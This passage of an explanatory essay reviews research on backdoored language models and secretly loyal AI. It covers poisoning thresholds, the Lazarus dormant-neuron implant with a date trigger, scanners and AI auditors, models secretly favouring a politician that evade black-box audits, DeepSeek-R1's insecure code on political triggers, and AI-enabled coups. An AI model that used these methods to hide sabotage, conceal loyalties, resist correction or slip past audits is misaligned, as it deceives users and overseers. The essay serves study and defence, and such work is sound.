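Other methods examine only the model's answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far an answer's meaning is from that of normal answers, and reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives. The paper tested only one backdoored model and leaves tests on insecure code to future work. Sabotaged code is probably harder to detect, since a program with one subtle flaw looks much like a program without it.

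A backdoor is far easier to find when the auditor can see the training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent correctly identified a backdoor and its trigger after examining 12,000 training examples, about half of which contained the trigger. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could run this check, but someone who downloads a stranger's model usually can't, because the training data isn't included.

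### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

Hubinger and colleagues controlled all of their models' training. An outsider who can only plant text on the web has much less influence. Earlier research assumed that this attacker would have to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which would mean planting more text for larger models because they train on more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents matters and the percentage hardly does. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much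 clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well the backdoor worked.

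Gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than sabotage, and a user would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. Their result shows how easily an outsider can get a backdoor into a model during training, but not whether the backdoor would remain when the developer releases the model.

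In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could later make an agent run an attacker's command. They trained three small models from scratch with poison in 0.1% of the text, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands. When the trigger was an ordinary detail of the user's request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The smaller models did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string in material that the agent read, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of an unpoisoned model.

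Counting one success in 32 attempts is generous to the attacker. If $p_i$ is the chance of success in a single attempt on prompt $i$, and the attempts are independent, the rate over $N$ prompts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^{32}\right]$$

A chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7% if it were the same for every prompt. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure is still appropriate because an agent in real use may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

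The experiment also suggests that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs depends on the behaviour it is meant to produce. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts. This figure is rough because it comes from a single training run with the weaker kind of trigger. Attacks succeeded more often on larger models, but even the largest was tiny by current standards, and it is unknown whether the trend continues in leading models.

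### Ten examples and under $100

An attacker who alters a finished open-weight model doesn't need to plant data on the web or make the backdoor survive clean post-training. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tried this in July 2026. According to Digital Trends, ten poisoned training examples were enough to make a model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

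*Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* reports that Paxton-Fear began with a harmless test, in which fine-tuning made a model switch from one style of naming variables to another, even when its instructions explicitly asked for the first. This test may be the more worrying one for developers, because it suggests that training can override a user's instructions.

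Press accounts describe a model that wrote vulnerable code consistently, which would make it less of a sleeper than Anthropic's models and easier for a code reviewer to catch. The security company AISLE made a more selective backdoor. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that five open-weight models with this backdoor behaved normally on every task tested outside the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. When asked to change a kernel file, they inserted potentially malicious code every time. AISLE sells security services and tested its own models, so the result shows that such a backdoor is feasible but provides little evidence of how well an independent reviewer would have detected it.

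Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, are also vulnerable. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in coding agents built on such models and used further training to restore most of the usefulness lost to the poisoning.

Too many poisoned training examples can work against the builder. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents that secretly send data to an attacker, confirms that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples. But when these outnumber the harmless ones, the agent begins to misbehave without the trigger. Training on insecure code can also make a model hostile in unrelated conversations. A saboteur would want to avoid such side effects because they could reveal the backdoor.

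### Microsoft's scanner

Someone who downloads an altered model usually has neither the training data nor any idea what the trigger might be. In February 2026 Microsoft released research on a scanner that requires only the model itself. It relies on three ways backdoored models tend to differ from clean ones.

One is the effect of the trigger on attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a prompt most influence the next word. In a backdoored model, the trigger draws attention to itself almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output less random. Researchers measure this randomness as entropy,

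$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible next token. A request for a poem leaves many openings possible, so $H$ is fairly high. A trigger that forces one fixed reply puts nearly all the probability on a single continuation, and $H$ falls towards zero.

Another signature is that a backdoored model memorises its poisoned training examples unusually well. The right prompt can make it reproduce fragments of them, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks them by how strongly they cause the other effects.

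The last signature is that triggers are fuzzy. Part of the trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often activates the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to reconstruct the exact phrase. But this may depend on how the builder trained the model. When Souly and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with phrases that resembled the trigger, the models mostly still refused harmful requests, so this signature would be less useful for finding backdoors like theirs.

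Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that the scanner works with few false alarms. AI News (2026) reports that the tests included 47 backdoored models. AI-Radar's *Microsoft svela metodo per stanare backdoor dormienti in modelli AI* gives a detection rate of about 88% for backdoors with a fixed output and no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models is a small sample for estimating the false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 13.

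Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to many different outputs, as it does in models that write insecure code, the kind of backdoor that *Sleeper Agents* made famous. The entropy signature is probably weaker in these models because there are many ways to write a flawed program, so the trigger leaves the output nearly as varied as before. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with insecure-code backdoors.

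Memorisation can also fail as a clue. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. When researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The trigger was a theme with no fixed wording, so the model had no single phrase to memorise.

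### Lazarus

Nine months later, in *Lazare, veni foras*, another Microsoft team (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) described Lazarus, a method for inserting a backdoor with very little training, if any. A model's neurons are small units that respond to patterns in text and influence the next word, and Lazarus exploits the ones that hardly ever affect the output. An attacker can alter fewer than ten of these dormant neurons so that they stay inactive in ordinary use but make the model output the attacker's command when a trigger appears. Because these neurons did almost nothing before, the rest of the model's behaviour barely changes.

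The trigger can be a mundane event. In one scenario, an agent is doing a routine task when the computer's date changes to 1 January 2027. The agent then runs a command that gives an outsider access to everything it can reach. The attacker has to be able to change the stored weights, but doesn't need access to the victim's computer. The attacker could be a stranger who uploads an altered copy of the model to a public site, or an employee who tampers with a company's own model before release.

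Zeng and colleagues tested Lazarus on three open-weight models. They altered seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, and the model then produced the command in at least 98.8% of sessions with the trigger. The success rate for Qwen3.6-27B was 83.7%, but it fell to 51.0% when they used only 23 example sessions to make the changes. They never saw the complete command in a session without the trigger.

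These rates describe what the model would write at a given point in a recorded session. They don't measure how often an agent acting freely would complete the attack, which Zeng and colleagues list as a limitation. An agent's permissions could also stop the command from running.

The altered models did slightly worse on ordinary tests. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original Qwen model solved 41 of 88 and the two altered versions solved 37 each. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original scored 61.7% and the altered versions scored 57.5% and 60.4%. Differences this small can arise by chance, and a tester who had never seen the original's scores would have no reason to find the lower ones suspicious.

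No attacker is known to have used Lazarus. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* and ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* report that Microsoft had not seen it used in a real attack. Finding its core idea did not require a human specialist. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, found the idea in February 2026, and the Microsoft team spent the following months developing and testing it. Other people with coding agents may therefore be able to make similar discoveries.

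Lazarus probably leaves less evidence for Microsoft's earlier scanner to use. That scanner starts from poisoned training examples that the model has memorised, and changing a handful of neurons may not cause the model to memorise any.

### Can an audit find the changed neurons?

Microsoft responded to Lazarus by having AI agents inspect the weights. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected in ITPro that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. Kirkwood added that catching experimental changes doesn't prove that a scanner can catch changes that an attacker has designed to evade it.

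For their research paper, Zeng and colleagues assembled 114 altered models and 103 clean ones, then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to examine each in a separate session of up to two hours. The auditors could run the model and read its weights, but had no original model to compare it with and no hint about the trigger. The team also built a detector based on weight patterns that Lazarus tends to leave, drawing partly on what the AI auditors had noticed, and tested it on a smaller set of models.

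| Auditor | Altered models flagged | Altered models called clean | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 0 of 114 | 1 of 103 (1.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 47 of 114 (41.2%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) |
| Purpose-built detector | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 35 (8.6%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |

GPT-6 Astra never called an altered model clean, but this makes it look more reliable than it is, because it didn't call any clean model clean either. It gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean models, so a user learns very little from the lack of a verdict. Opus 5.5 cleared most of the clean models, but also two in five of the altered ones.

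The false-positive rates matter most on a large site. If altered weights were as rare as the malicious templates that Düzgün found on Hugging Face, five among 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, the purpose-built detector would flag about 21,900 clean repositories along with four or five bad ones:

$$226{,}305 \times 0.097 \approx 21{,}900$$

Opus 5.5 would wrongly flag about 4,400 models. At up to two hours each, the audits could take about 450,000 hours of agent time. These methods make more sense for a company checking the few models it plans to use than for screening everything on a public site.

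Publishing the paper answers part of Kirkwood's objection, but Zeng and colleagues still give no cost per audit. They made all their altered models from three originals using the same basic method, and they haven't tested the detector on other kinds of alteration. Until someone does, the 91.4% applies only to an attacker who uses Lazarus as published and doesn't try to avoid detection.

### Comparing a model with its original

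Comparing the model's weights with the originals would be more reliable. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that dependable detection requires this comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while an implant of this type changes a few weights a lot, so the implant's changes should stand out even if the altered model has also had legitimate training.

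This is also the main dispute between Semgrep and its critics. Isaac Evans and Cris Thomas, colleagues of Paxton-Fear, argue that even when the weights are public, we have almost no ability to predict what a model will do. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that access to the weights makes an audit possible, and cites the success of Anthropic's probes. It adds that a tampered copy has a different hash (a short code computed from a file's contents), so users who insist on the official release won't receive it by mistake.

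The reply is right about altered copies, but comparing hashes helps only if the user wants an exact copy of the official release and that release is clean. Many people deliberately download someone else's compressed or fine-tuned version, whose hash never matches the official one. If the backdoor entered through poisoned pretraining data, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, or through an insider at the developer, the official release already contains it, so the hash matches and no clean version exists for comparison. Evans and Thomas have the stronger argument in these cases, because the user must again predict behaviour from the weights.

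Given these gaps, the Lazarus team also recommends limiting the damage a backdoored agent can do. Users can keep credentials out of its reach, record its commands and require a person's approval before it takes a consequential action. These measures don't depend on knowing the trigger. They offer less protection against an agent that hides a flaw in the code it writes, since the harm may come much later, when someone runs the program elsewhere.

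### What the builder needs from such a model

For a backdoor with a fixed trigger $t$ and a fixed harmful action $a$, the builder's requirements are simple to state:

$$P(a \mid t) \approx 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(a \mid \text{no } t) \approx 0$$

The model must also perform normally in every other respect. Zeng and colleagues measured how often the command appeared with the trigger, how often it appeared without it, and how much the model's other predictions changed. None of these tests relies on the model to report truthfully, so, as with any fixed backdoor, the adversary lacks the usual reason to keep the model honest. Honesty would even work against the adversary if the model disclosed the backdoor to anyone who asked.

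But the builder has a reason to keep the model truthful about nearly everything else, since honesty toward the victim in ordinary work helps hide the backdoor. A coding agent that gave bad advice or wrote broken programs would lose its users, or at least attract scrutiny, before the trigger appeared.

Dormancy may be the harder requirement to meet. The best evidence for Lazarus includes 2,169 sessions without the trigger in which the Nemotron model never produced the command. This is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 in 700. An agent with many users could run that many sessions in a day, and one unexplained command might be enough to expose the backdoor. Fuzzy triggers add to the risk because something close to the trigger could activate the backdoor on the wrong machine.

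The cases also differ in who is doing the deceiving. When someone alters a model with Lazarus and passes it off as safe, only that person is deceiving anyone, as with PoisonGPT, because the model probably has no information about its backdoor that it could report. Anthropic's scratchpad models came much closer to deceiving people themselves, since they wrote out reasons for misleading their trainers and then acted on them, though their builders had deliberately built in this behavior.

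Fixed commands are also a limited form of sabotage. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant a more flexible backdoor that survives training equally well, such as one that makes the agent invent a subtle flaw to suit each program it edits. The attacker wouldn't know in advance where those flaws were. To exploit one, they would have to find it themselves or get the agent to tell them truthfully where it was.

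## Models trained to favour one politician in secret

A fixed backdoor leaves the model no decisions to make, so it doesn't suit a builder who wants lasting help for a particular person, company or government in situations nobody can list beforehand. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes the difference between backdoors and secret loyalties as one between specifying a behaviour and specifying a goal. A model given a goal such as advancing somebody's interests has to work out who that person is and what they want, recognise an opportunity, and judge whether acting on it would be too risky.

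### Definition and two dimensions

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues set two conditions for a secret loyalty in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, their summary of the paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). Somebody must have intentionally caused the model to advance a specific actor's interests, and this must not have been disclosed to the operators, auditors, users or other affected parties. A model that follows published instructions to favour its maker doesn't count. Unintended favouritism doesn't count either, and xAI gave that explanation for its Grok 4 model's habit of consulting Elon Musk's views on some political questions.

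Secret loyalties vary in activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour, from conversations containing a specific password to all conversations. Action breadth is how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do for its principal, the actor it serves.

| Activation | The builder fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
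|---|---|---|
| Narrow: a password, date or other set signal | Ordinary backdoor, such as a coding agent that runs one command on a certain date | Model that starts pursuing its principal's aims once it reads a password |
| Broad: many or all conversations | Adviser that recommends its builder's fund whenever investments come up | Strategic agent that looks for chances to help its principal and picks the means |

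Researchers have built many models that resemble ordinary backdoors, but none that is clearly at the opposite extreme, a strategic agent that judges for itself when and how to act. Kwon and colleagues treat it as an open question whether current methods can produce one.

### From coups to an experiment

Interest in secret loyalties grew out of a larger worry about coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, and that three things would raise the risk: AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to AI capabilities useful in a coup. Soldiers and officials can refuse to join a coup, but AI systems secretly loyal to its leader might not. The paper recommended that AI projects audit their models for secret loyalties.

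*Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* describes how the group's founder heard Davidson on a podcast and proposed applying the methods of *Sleeper Agents* to loyal models. In the resulting experiment, reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to favour one real politician, whom the paper calls A.

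The loyalty appears when a user with extreme views wants to act on them in a way that would help politician A. The model then encourages the user, even towards political violence or sabotage. It is meant to refuse users who want to do the same for another politician, and to answer A's peaceful supporters as any assistant would.

Lamerton and Roger describe these as the first models with a narrow secret loyalty. At least one other research model fits the broader description of a secretly loyal model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests models with documented hidden behaviours from the AuditBench collection. One of them subtly favours Russian geopolitical interests when it analyses policy.

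### How reliably the loyalty appeared

For their measurements, Lamerton and Roger define a loyalty statistically. If $c$ is the activation condition, the trained model must satisfy

$$P_{\text{trained}}(\text{favours } A \mid c) > P_{\text{original}}(\text{favours } A \mid c)$$

and behave like the original model when $c$ is absent. This definition refers only to outputs. A model can meet it without having any goal, or any idea of what A wants beyond what it learned from the training examples. An earlier post with the same title, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, places the models between a backdoor and a full secret loyalty, since the activation condition is more flexible than a fixed trigger but the builder still determines the behaviour.

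The activation rate is the share of suitable conversations in which the loyalty appeared, and selectivity is the share of unsuitable conversations in which it did not. The static tests in the table are sets of prepared prompts designed to expose the loyalty. Each percentage in the last two columns comes from 150 replies.

| Model size | Activation rate | Selectivity: no extreme intent | Selectivity: another politician | Static detection, principal known | Static detection, principal and condition known |
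|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 6.0% | 16.7% |

An AI judge decided whether each conversation showed the loyalty. It agreed with a human reader on 45 of 50 conversations, and all five errors were false positives, so the true activation rates are probably slightly lower than reported. The test conversations came from a different AI model than the training conversations, which makes it less likely that the loyal models were just recognising a familiar style.

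In ordinary use the models were almost unchanged. Lamerton and Roger compared the trained and original models' predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where $P(v)$ and $Q(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and trained models give to the next token $v$. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. On everyday conversations the average was below 0.006 for all three sizes.

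The loyalty was much harder to teach than a backdoor. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed about 60,000 to work 70% of the time. Kwon had predicted such a gap and saw it as good news for defenders, who have more chances to find poisoned data when an attacker needs more of it. The comparison covers only one model size, and this loyalty is far simpler than strategic loyalty.

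### What the audits found

Lamerton and Roger then played the auditor, using only black-box methods, which examine a model's answers but not its weights. They gave the auditor five levels of knowledge. At the lowest, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor also knew that models can have secret loyalties. At the next two, the auditor also knew either the activation condition or the principal, and at the highest, both.

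The static tests used five techniques, including direct questions and starting a confession for the model to finish. None of them revealed the loyalty in any model unless the auditor knew the principal, and knowing only the activation condition did not help. When the auditor knew the principal, individual techniques succeeded 0% to 17% of the time on the three main models.

These percentages are per reply, so an auditor who names the right politician can still succeed by collecting many replies. With 150 replies from each model, the auditor got between five and nine successes. One would be enough if the auditor could recognise it, but that is harder in a real audit. Models under pressure often invent secret loyalties, so Lamerton and Roger checked every suspicious reply against the loyalty they had planted. Only 71 of the 106 replies flagged by the AI judge passed this check, and the unaltered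 models' detection rate after it was zero. A real auditor wouldn't know the planted loyalty and would have to investigate the invented ones too.

Petri, an automated auditor developed by Anthropic, holds whole conversations with a model instead of sending prepared prompts. It could not reliably separate the loyal models from unaltered ones until it was given both the principal and the condition. Even then it produced false alarms. Human readers saw behaviour favouring A in 40% of its conversations with the smallest trained model, but in 70% of those with the unaltered version. The earlier post gives the plausible explanation that the loyalty consists of helping with something the model should refuse, and a small model often does that for anyone. Training the loyal version to refuse when the condition was not met may have made it safer overall than the original.

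The models' weakness as loyal agents also made them harder for Petri to detect. When given full knowledge, Petri brought out the behaviour in only 40 to 50% of conversations with the three main models, compared with about 70% on the prepared test set. In versions trained on data with a smaller share of harmful examples, the behaviour appeared in 3 of 300 Petri conversations across all five levels, although these versions still showed it 55.5% to 64.5% of the time on the test set. An auditor cannot observe a behaviour that hardly ever occurs, but the principal also gains little from it. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better training data could make the loyalty more general. That would make it more useful to the principal and might also make it easier to find.

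Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) had guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. The experiment gives reason to doubt this for narrow loyalties, but it doesn't test broad ones, which would give an auditor more chances to notice something odd.

Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each of three datasets and rated how concerning they were.

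| Harmful share of the training data | Conversations given the top rating | Of these, harmful examples planted by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Anyone who read the few flagged conversations in any of the datasets would have found one in which an assistant encourages political violence, which a developer could not innocently explain. But the monitor also flagged two harmless conversations in each dataset. At that rate of false alarms, if an attacker needed only one harmful example in a thousand, only about one flag in 50 would be correct. As with backdoors, people who download a finished model can rarely use this method.

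### Widening the loyalty

In a follow-up experiment in September 2026, researchers tried to move the smallest of Lamerton and Roger's models towards the strategic corner by giving it a wider choice of actions. They used constitutional training, in which another AI criticises and scores a model's answers against written principles. Anthropic developed this method to make models safer, but here the principles rewarded varied ways of helping A, concealment, and loyalty to the right person.

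The researchers sorted the model's actions into five types and used entropy, the measure of randomness that Microsoft's backdoor scanner also uses, to measure how evenly the model used them. Entropy rose from 0.54 to 0.81. The original loyal model had mostly encouraged users and given them information, while the final one used all five types and had begun to attack the reputations of A's opponents. The final model was also more selective, as its success at ignoring requests on behalf of other politicians rose from about 74% to 92%.

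Static tests still detected nothing unless the auditor knew who the principal was. With that knowledge, the detection rate was 19%, up from 10% before the extra training. A wider range of actions may therefore have made the loyalty slightly easier to expose.

This is a small study of one model and one politician, and an AI judge did most of the measuring. Its starting figure of 74% is far below the 99% that Lamerton and Roger reported for the same model, so the two teams' tests probably differed in difficulty. Because the attacker's side wrote the constitution, the result does not show that a developer's ordinary constitutional training would widen a loyalty, and such training might even weaken one. Using more of five rewarded types of action is also much simpler than devising a plan.

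### Can the principal trust the model?

The further a model moves towards that corner, the more its principal has to trust it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that the attacker has to align the model with the principal and be confident that this has worked. An attacker who is wrongly confident could hand power to systems that appear loyal but secretly have a different goal.

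Lamerton and Roger's experiment includes a small example of a loyalty going wrong. A cruder version of the 7-billion-parameter model showed the trained behaviour in 77% of suitable conversations, more often than the main models. But it also showed the behaviour in 39 of 100 conversations with extremists who wanted to act against A, and in 19 of 100 where the extremist supported another politician. It seems to have learned to encourage extremism that concerned A, whether or not it helped A. The researchers discovered this because they thought to test for it, but the principal of a strategic agent could not test every situation the agent might face.

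The principal could ask the model instead, which is where honesty becomes important. But the builder has trained this model to conceal its purpose, so it has to make an exception for the principal. The principal also needs some reason to believe the answer. Let $L$ mean that the model is loyal and $y$ that it professes loyalty. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(L \mid y)}{P(\text{not } L \mid y)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not } L)} \times \frac{P(y \mid L)}{P(y \mid \text{not } L)}$$

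If a model with some other hidden goal would be just as likely to profess loyalty, the last fraction equals one and the principal learns nothing from the answer. So a principal who badly needs truthful reports may still be unable to confirm their truthfulness by asking the model. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the model's internal activity or its behaviour when it has no sign that the principal is watching.

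To make an exception for the principal, a model also needs a way to recognise them. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that a model might rely on a password, knowledge that only the principal has, or the principal's writing style. Defenders can exploit any of these by impersonating the principal and seeing what the model does. A model that readily confesses to its principal is easier for the principal to check, but it would also confess to a successful impostor.

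Forethought describes a different attack, which fits much better with the claim that attackers preserve honesty. A password makes the model drop its safeguards and help with whatever the user asks next, while everyone else gets the ordinary assistant. The person with the password wants the same things as someone who strips a model's refusals for their own use. Forethought considers this attack less worrying than a secret loyalty but possibly harder to defend against.

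The experiment with politician A measures only favouritism towards A, who never takes part in the conversations. It does not test whether the models would report truthfully to A, recognise A or follow A's instructions. It is also unclear whether the models were lying when they failed to admit their loyalty, since they may have had no information about it. In the successful audit that Lamerton and Roger reproduce, the model begins to behave as trained once the auditor names A, but it never describes its loyalty.

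### How serious the threat could become

Kwon and colleagues argue that secretly controlling a model becomes more valuable as people give it more work. Frontier models already serve military personnel on classified networks, support targeting, write production code and help to build their successors. Forethought is most concerned about this last use. A secretly loyal model that does most of a company's AI research could tamper with the next model's training to pass on its loyalty, and eventually every system the company makes might secretly serve the same principal. Forethought thinks such attacks become potentially catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research.

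A loyal model would also have a human ally with money, authority or legal protection, which a model with an accidental goal lacks. But the politician it serves has family, property and a reputation to lose, and would presumably object to the destruction of the world. That rules out some of the worst outcomes people fear from AI systems with goals of their own.

Dave Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026) predicts that secret loyalties will become a serious risk within a few years. A loyalty planted midway through training has to survive the rest of it, so the attacker may have to make the model resist correction. The model might then also resist attempts by the person it is meant to serve to repair a faulty loyalty. Even so, *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that many attackers would tolerate a 90% risk of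 losing control of AI for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

### Are loyalties easier to stop than accidental misalignment?

Banerjee nevertheless gives five reasons for thinking that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment that nobody intended.

One argument is that whoever plants a loyalty needs a method, which defenders could also use to make loyal models and learn how to recognise them. Banerjee calls this a weak claim. Microsoft did something similar when it built a detector for its own Lazarus implants. But an attacker who learns how an audit works can keep altering the model until it passes. Knowing the method also may not be enough. Kwon describes an attack called Phantom Transfer, which used harmless-looking text to make models favour the United Kingdom. Filtering failed to stop it even when an AI judge was told exactly how the attack worked.

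Banerjee also expects attackers to direct an AI researcher inside the company to do the technical work, so defenders could monitor what people ask the company's AI systems to do. This works only if the attacker uses a system whose conversations someone else records. Senior executives may be able to bypass the monitoring, and outsiders can work on their own computers. Lamerton and Roger's models began as an open-weight release, which anyone could alter without the original developer seeing. Attackers may also compromise the monitor. Kwon and colleagues cite research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier.

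One attacker is unlikely to penetrate every company, so loyalties should also differ between companies, and their models could check each other's work. Banerjee concedes that this fails if one company pulls far ahead, and thinks that outcome is more likely than not. Poisoned training data shared by several developers could also give their models the same loyalty. Even comparison with a clean model can reveal a loyalty only if it affects the work under review. Lamerton and Roger's models differed so little from the originals in everyday conversation that comparing routine answers would probably reveal nothing.

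Deterrence is a stronger argument. There is nobody to punish for an accidental goal, but a person caught planting a loyalty can lose their job and their freedom, and would find it much harder to try again. The threat is weaker for states, since Banerjee and Aarne expect an insider to face criminal prosecution but a state to face diplomatic costs and perhaps sanctions. Investigators also have to identify the culprit, and knowing whom the model favours may not help. Politician A had no part in the experiment, and anyone could plant a loyalty to a rival to discredit them. If models sometimes develop loyalties by accident, as Grok 4's behaviour suggests they might, a real culprit could also claim that the loyalty was accidental.

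The remaining reason is that an attacker would plausibly make a model loyal to only a limited number of people and organisations. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority candidates, plus another 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. The audits of Lamerton and Roger's models support testing each candidate, since auditors made a few detections when they knew the principal and none when they didn't. Sending 150 static prompts for each of 25 candidates requires only 3,750 replies, and on the three main models the prompts that named A would have produced several true detections. But on the versions trained with a smaller share of harmful examples, the same tests produced at most one success in 150 replies.

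A more thorough search soon becomes expensive. If an auditor wants to try 100 possible activation conditions for each candidate and hold 20 Petri conversations for each combination, the total is

$$25 \times 100 \times 20 = 50{,}000$$

conversations, or 4 million for 2,000 candidates. The auditor also needs comparisons with other names and unaltered models, because a model that helps any extremist will look loyal to whichever politician the auditor mentions. When Lamerton and Roger ran static tests with full knowledge on the 7-billion model, they got an 18% detection rate for A and 4 to 8% for four other politicians. That gap is wide enough to be useful, and an auditor looking for accidental misalignment has no list of names with which to begin.

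## Deployed models suspected of serving a hidden interest

Lamerton and Roger could check every suspicious reply against the loyalty they had planted. People outside a company can't do this with its commercial models. They can see that a product treats some people or subjects differently, but they have to infer whether anyone intended it.

DeepSeek-R1 and Grok have attracted much of the suspicion. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, writes less secure code when a prompt mentions certain groups that Beijing regards as hostile. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up a false claim about South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025, and two months later a new version looked up Musk's opinions before giving an opinion.

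### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The evidence on R1 comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, a US security company, ran the full 671-billion-parameter model itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. One version told R1 that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. There were 121 versions, and R1 attempted each task five times with each:

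$$50 \times 121 \times 5 = 30{,}250 \text{ replies}$$

With no customer or place in the prompt, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the exact figure is 43%:

$$\frac{27.2 - 19}{19} \approx 0.43$$

In absolute terms, R1 wrote about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. That is weak evidence on its own, because each version of the prompt produced only 250 replies, making the gap a little over two standard errors, and about six of the 120 versions compared with the baseline would pass the usual significance test by luck. The overall pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and three subjects with so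 much in common are unlikely to have turned up by chance.

An AI judge rated the code. Its accuracy was 91% on 85 replies that a person had also rated.

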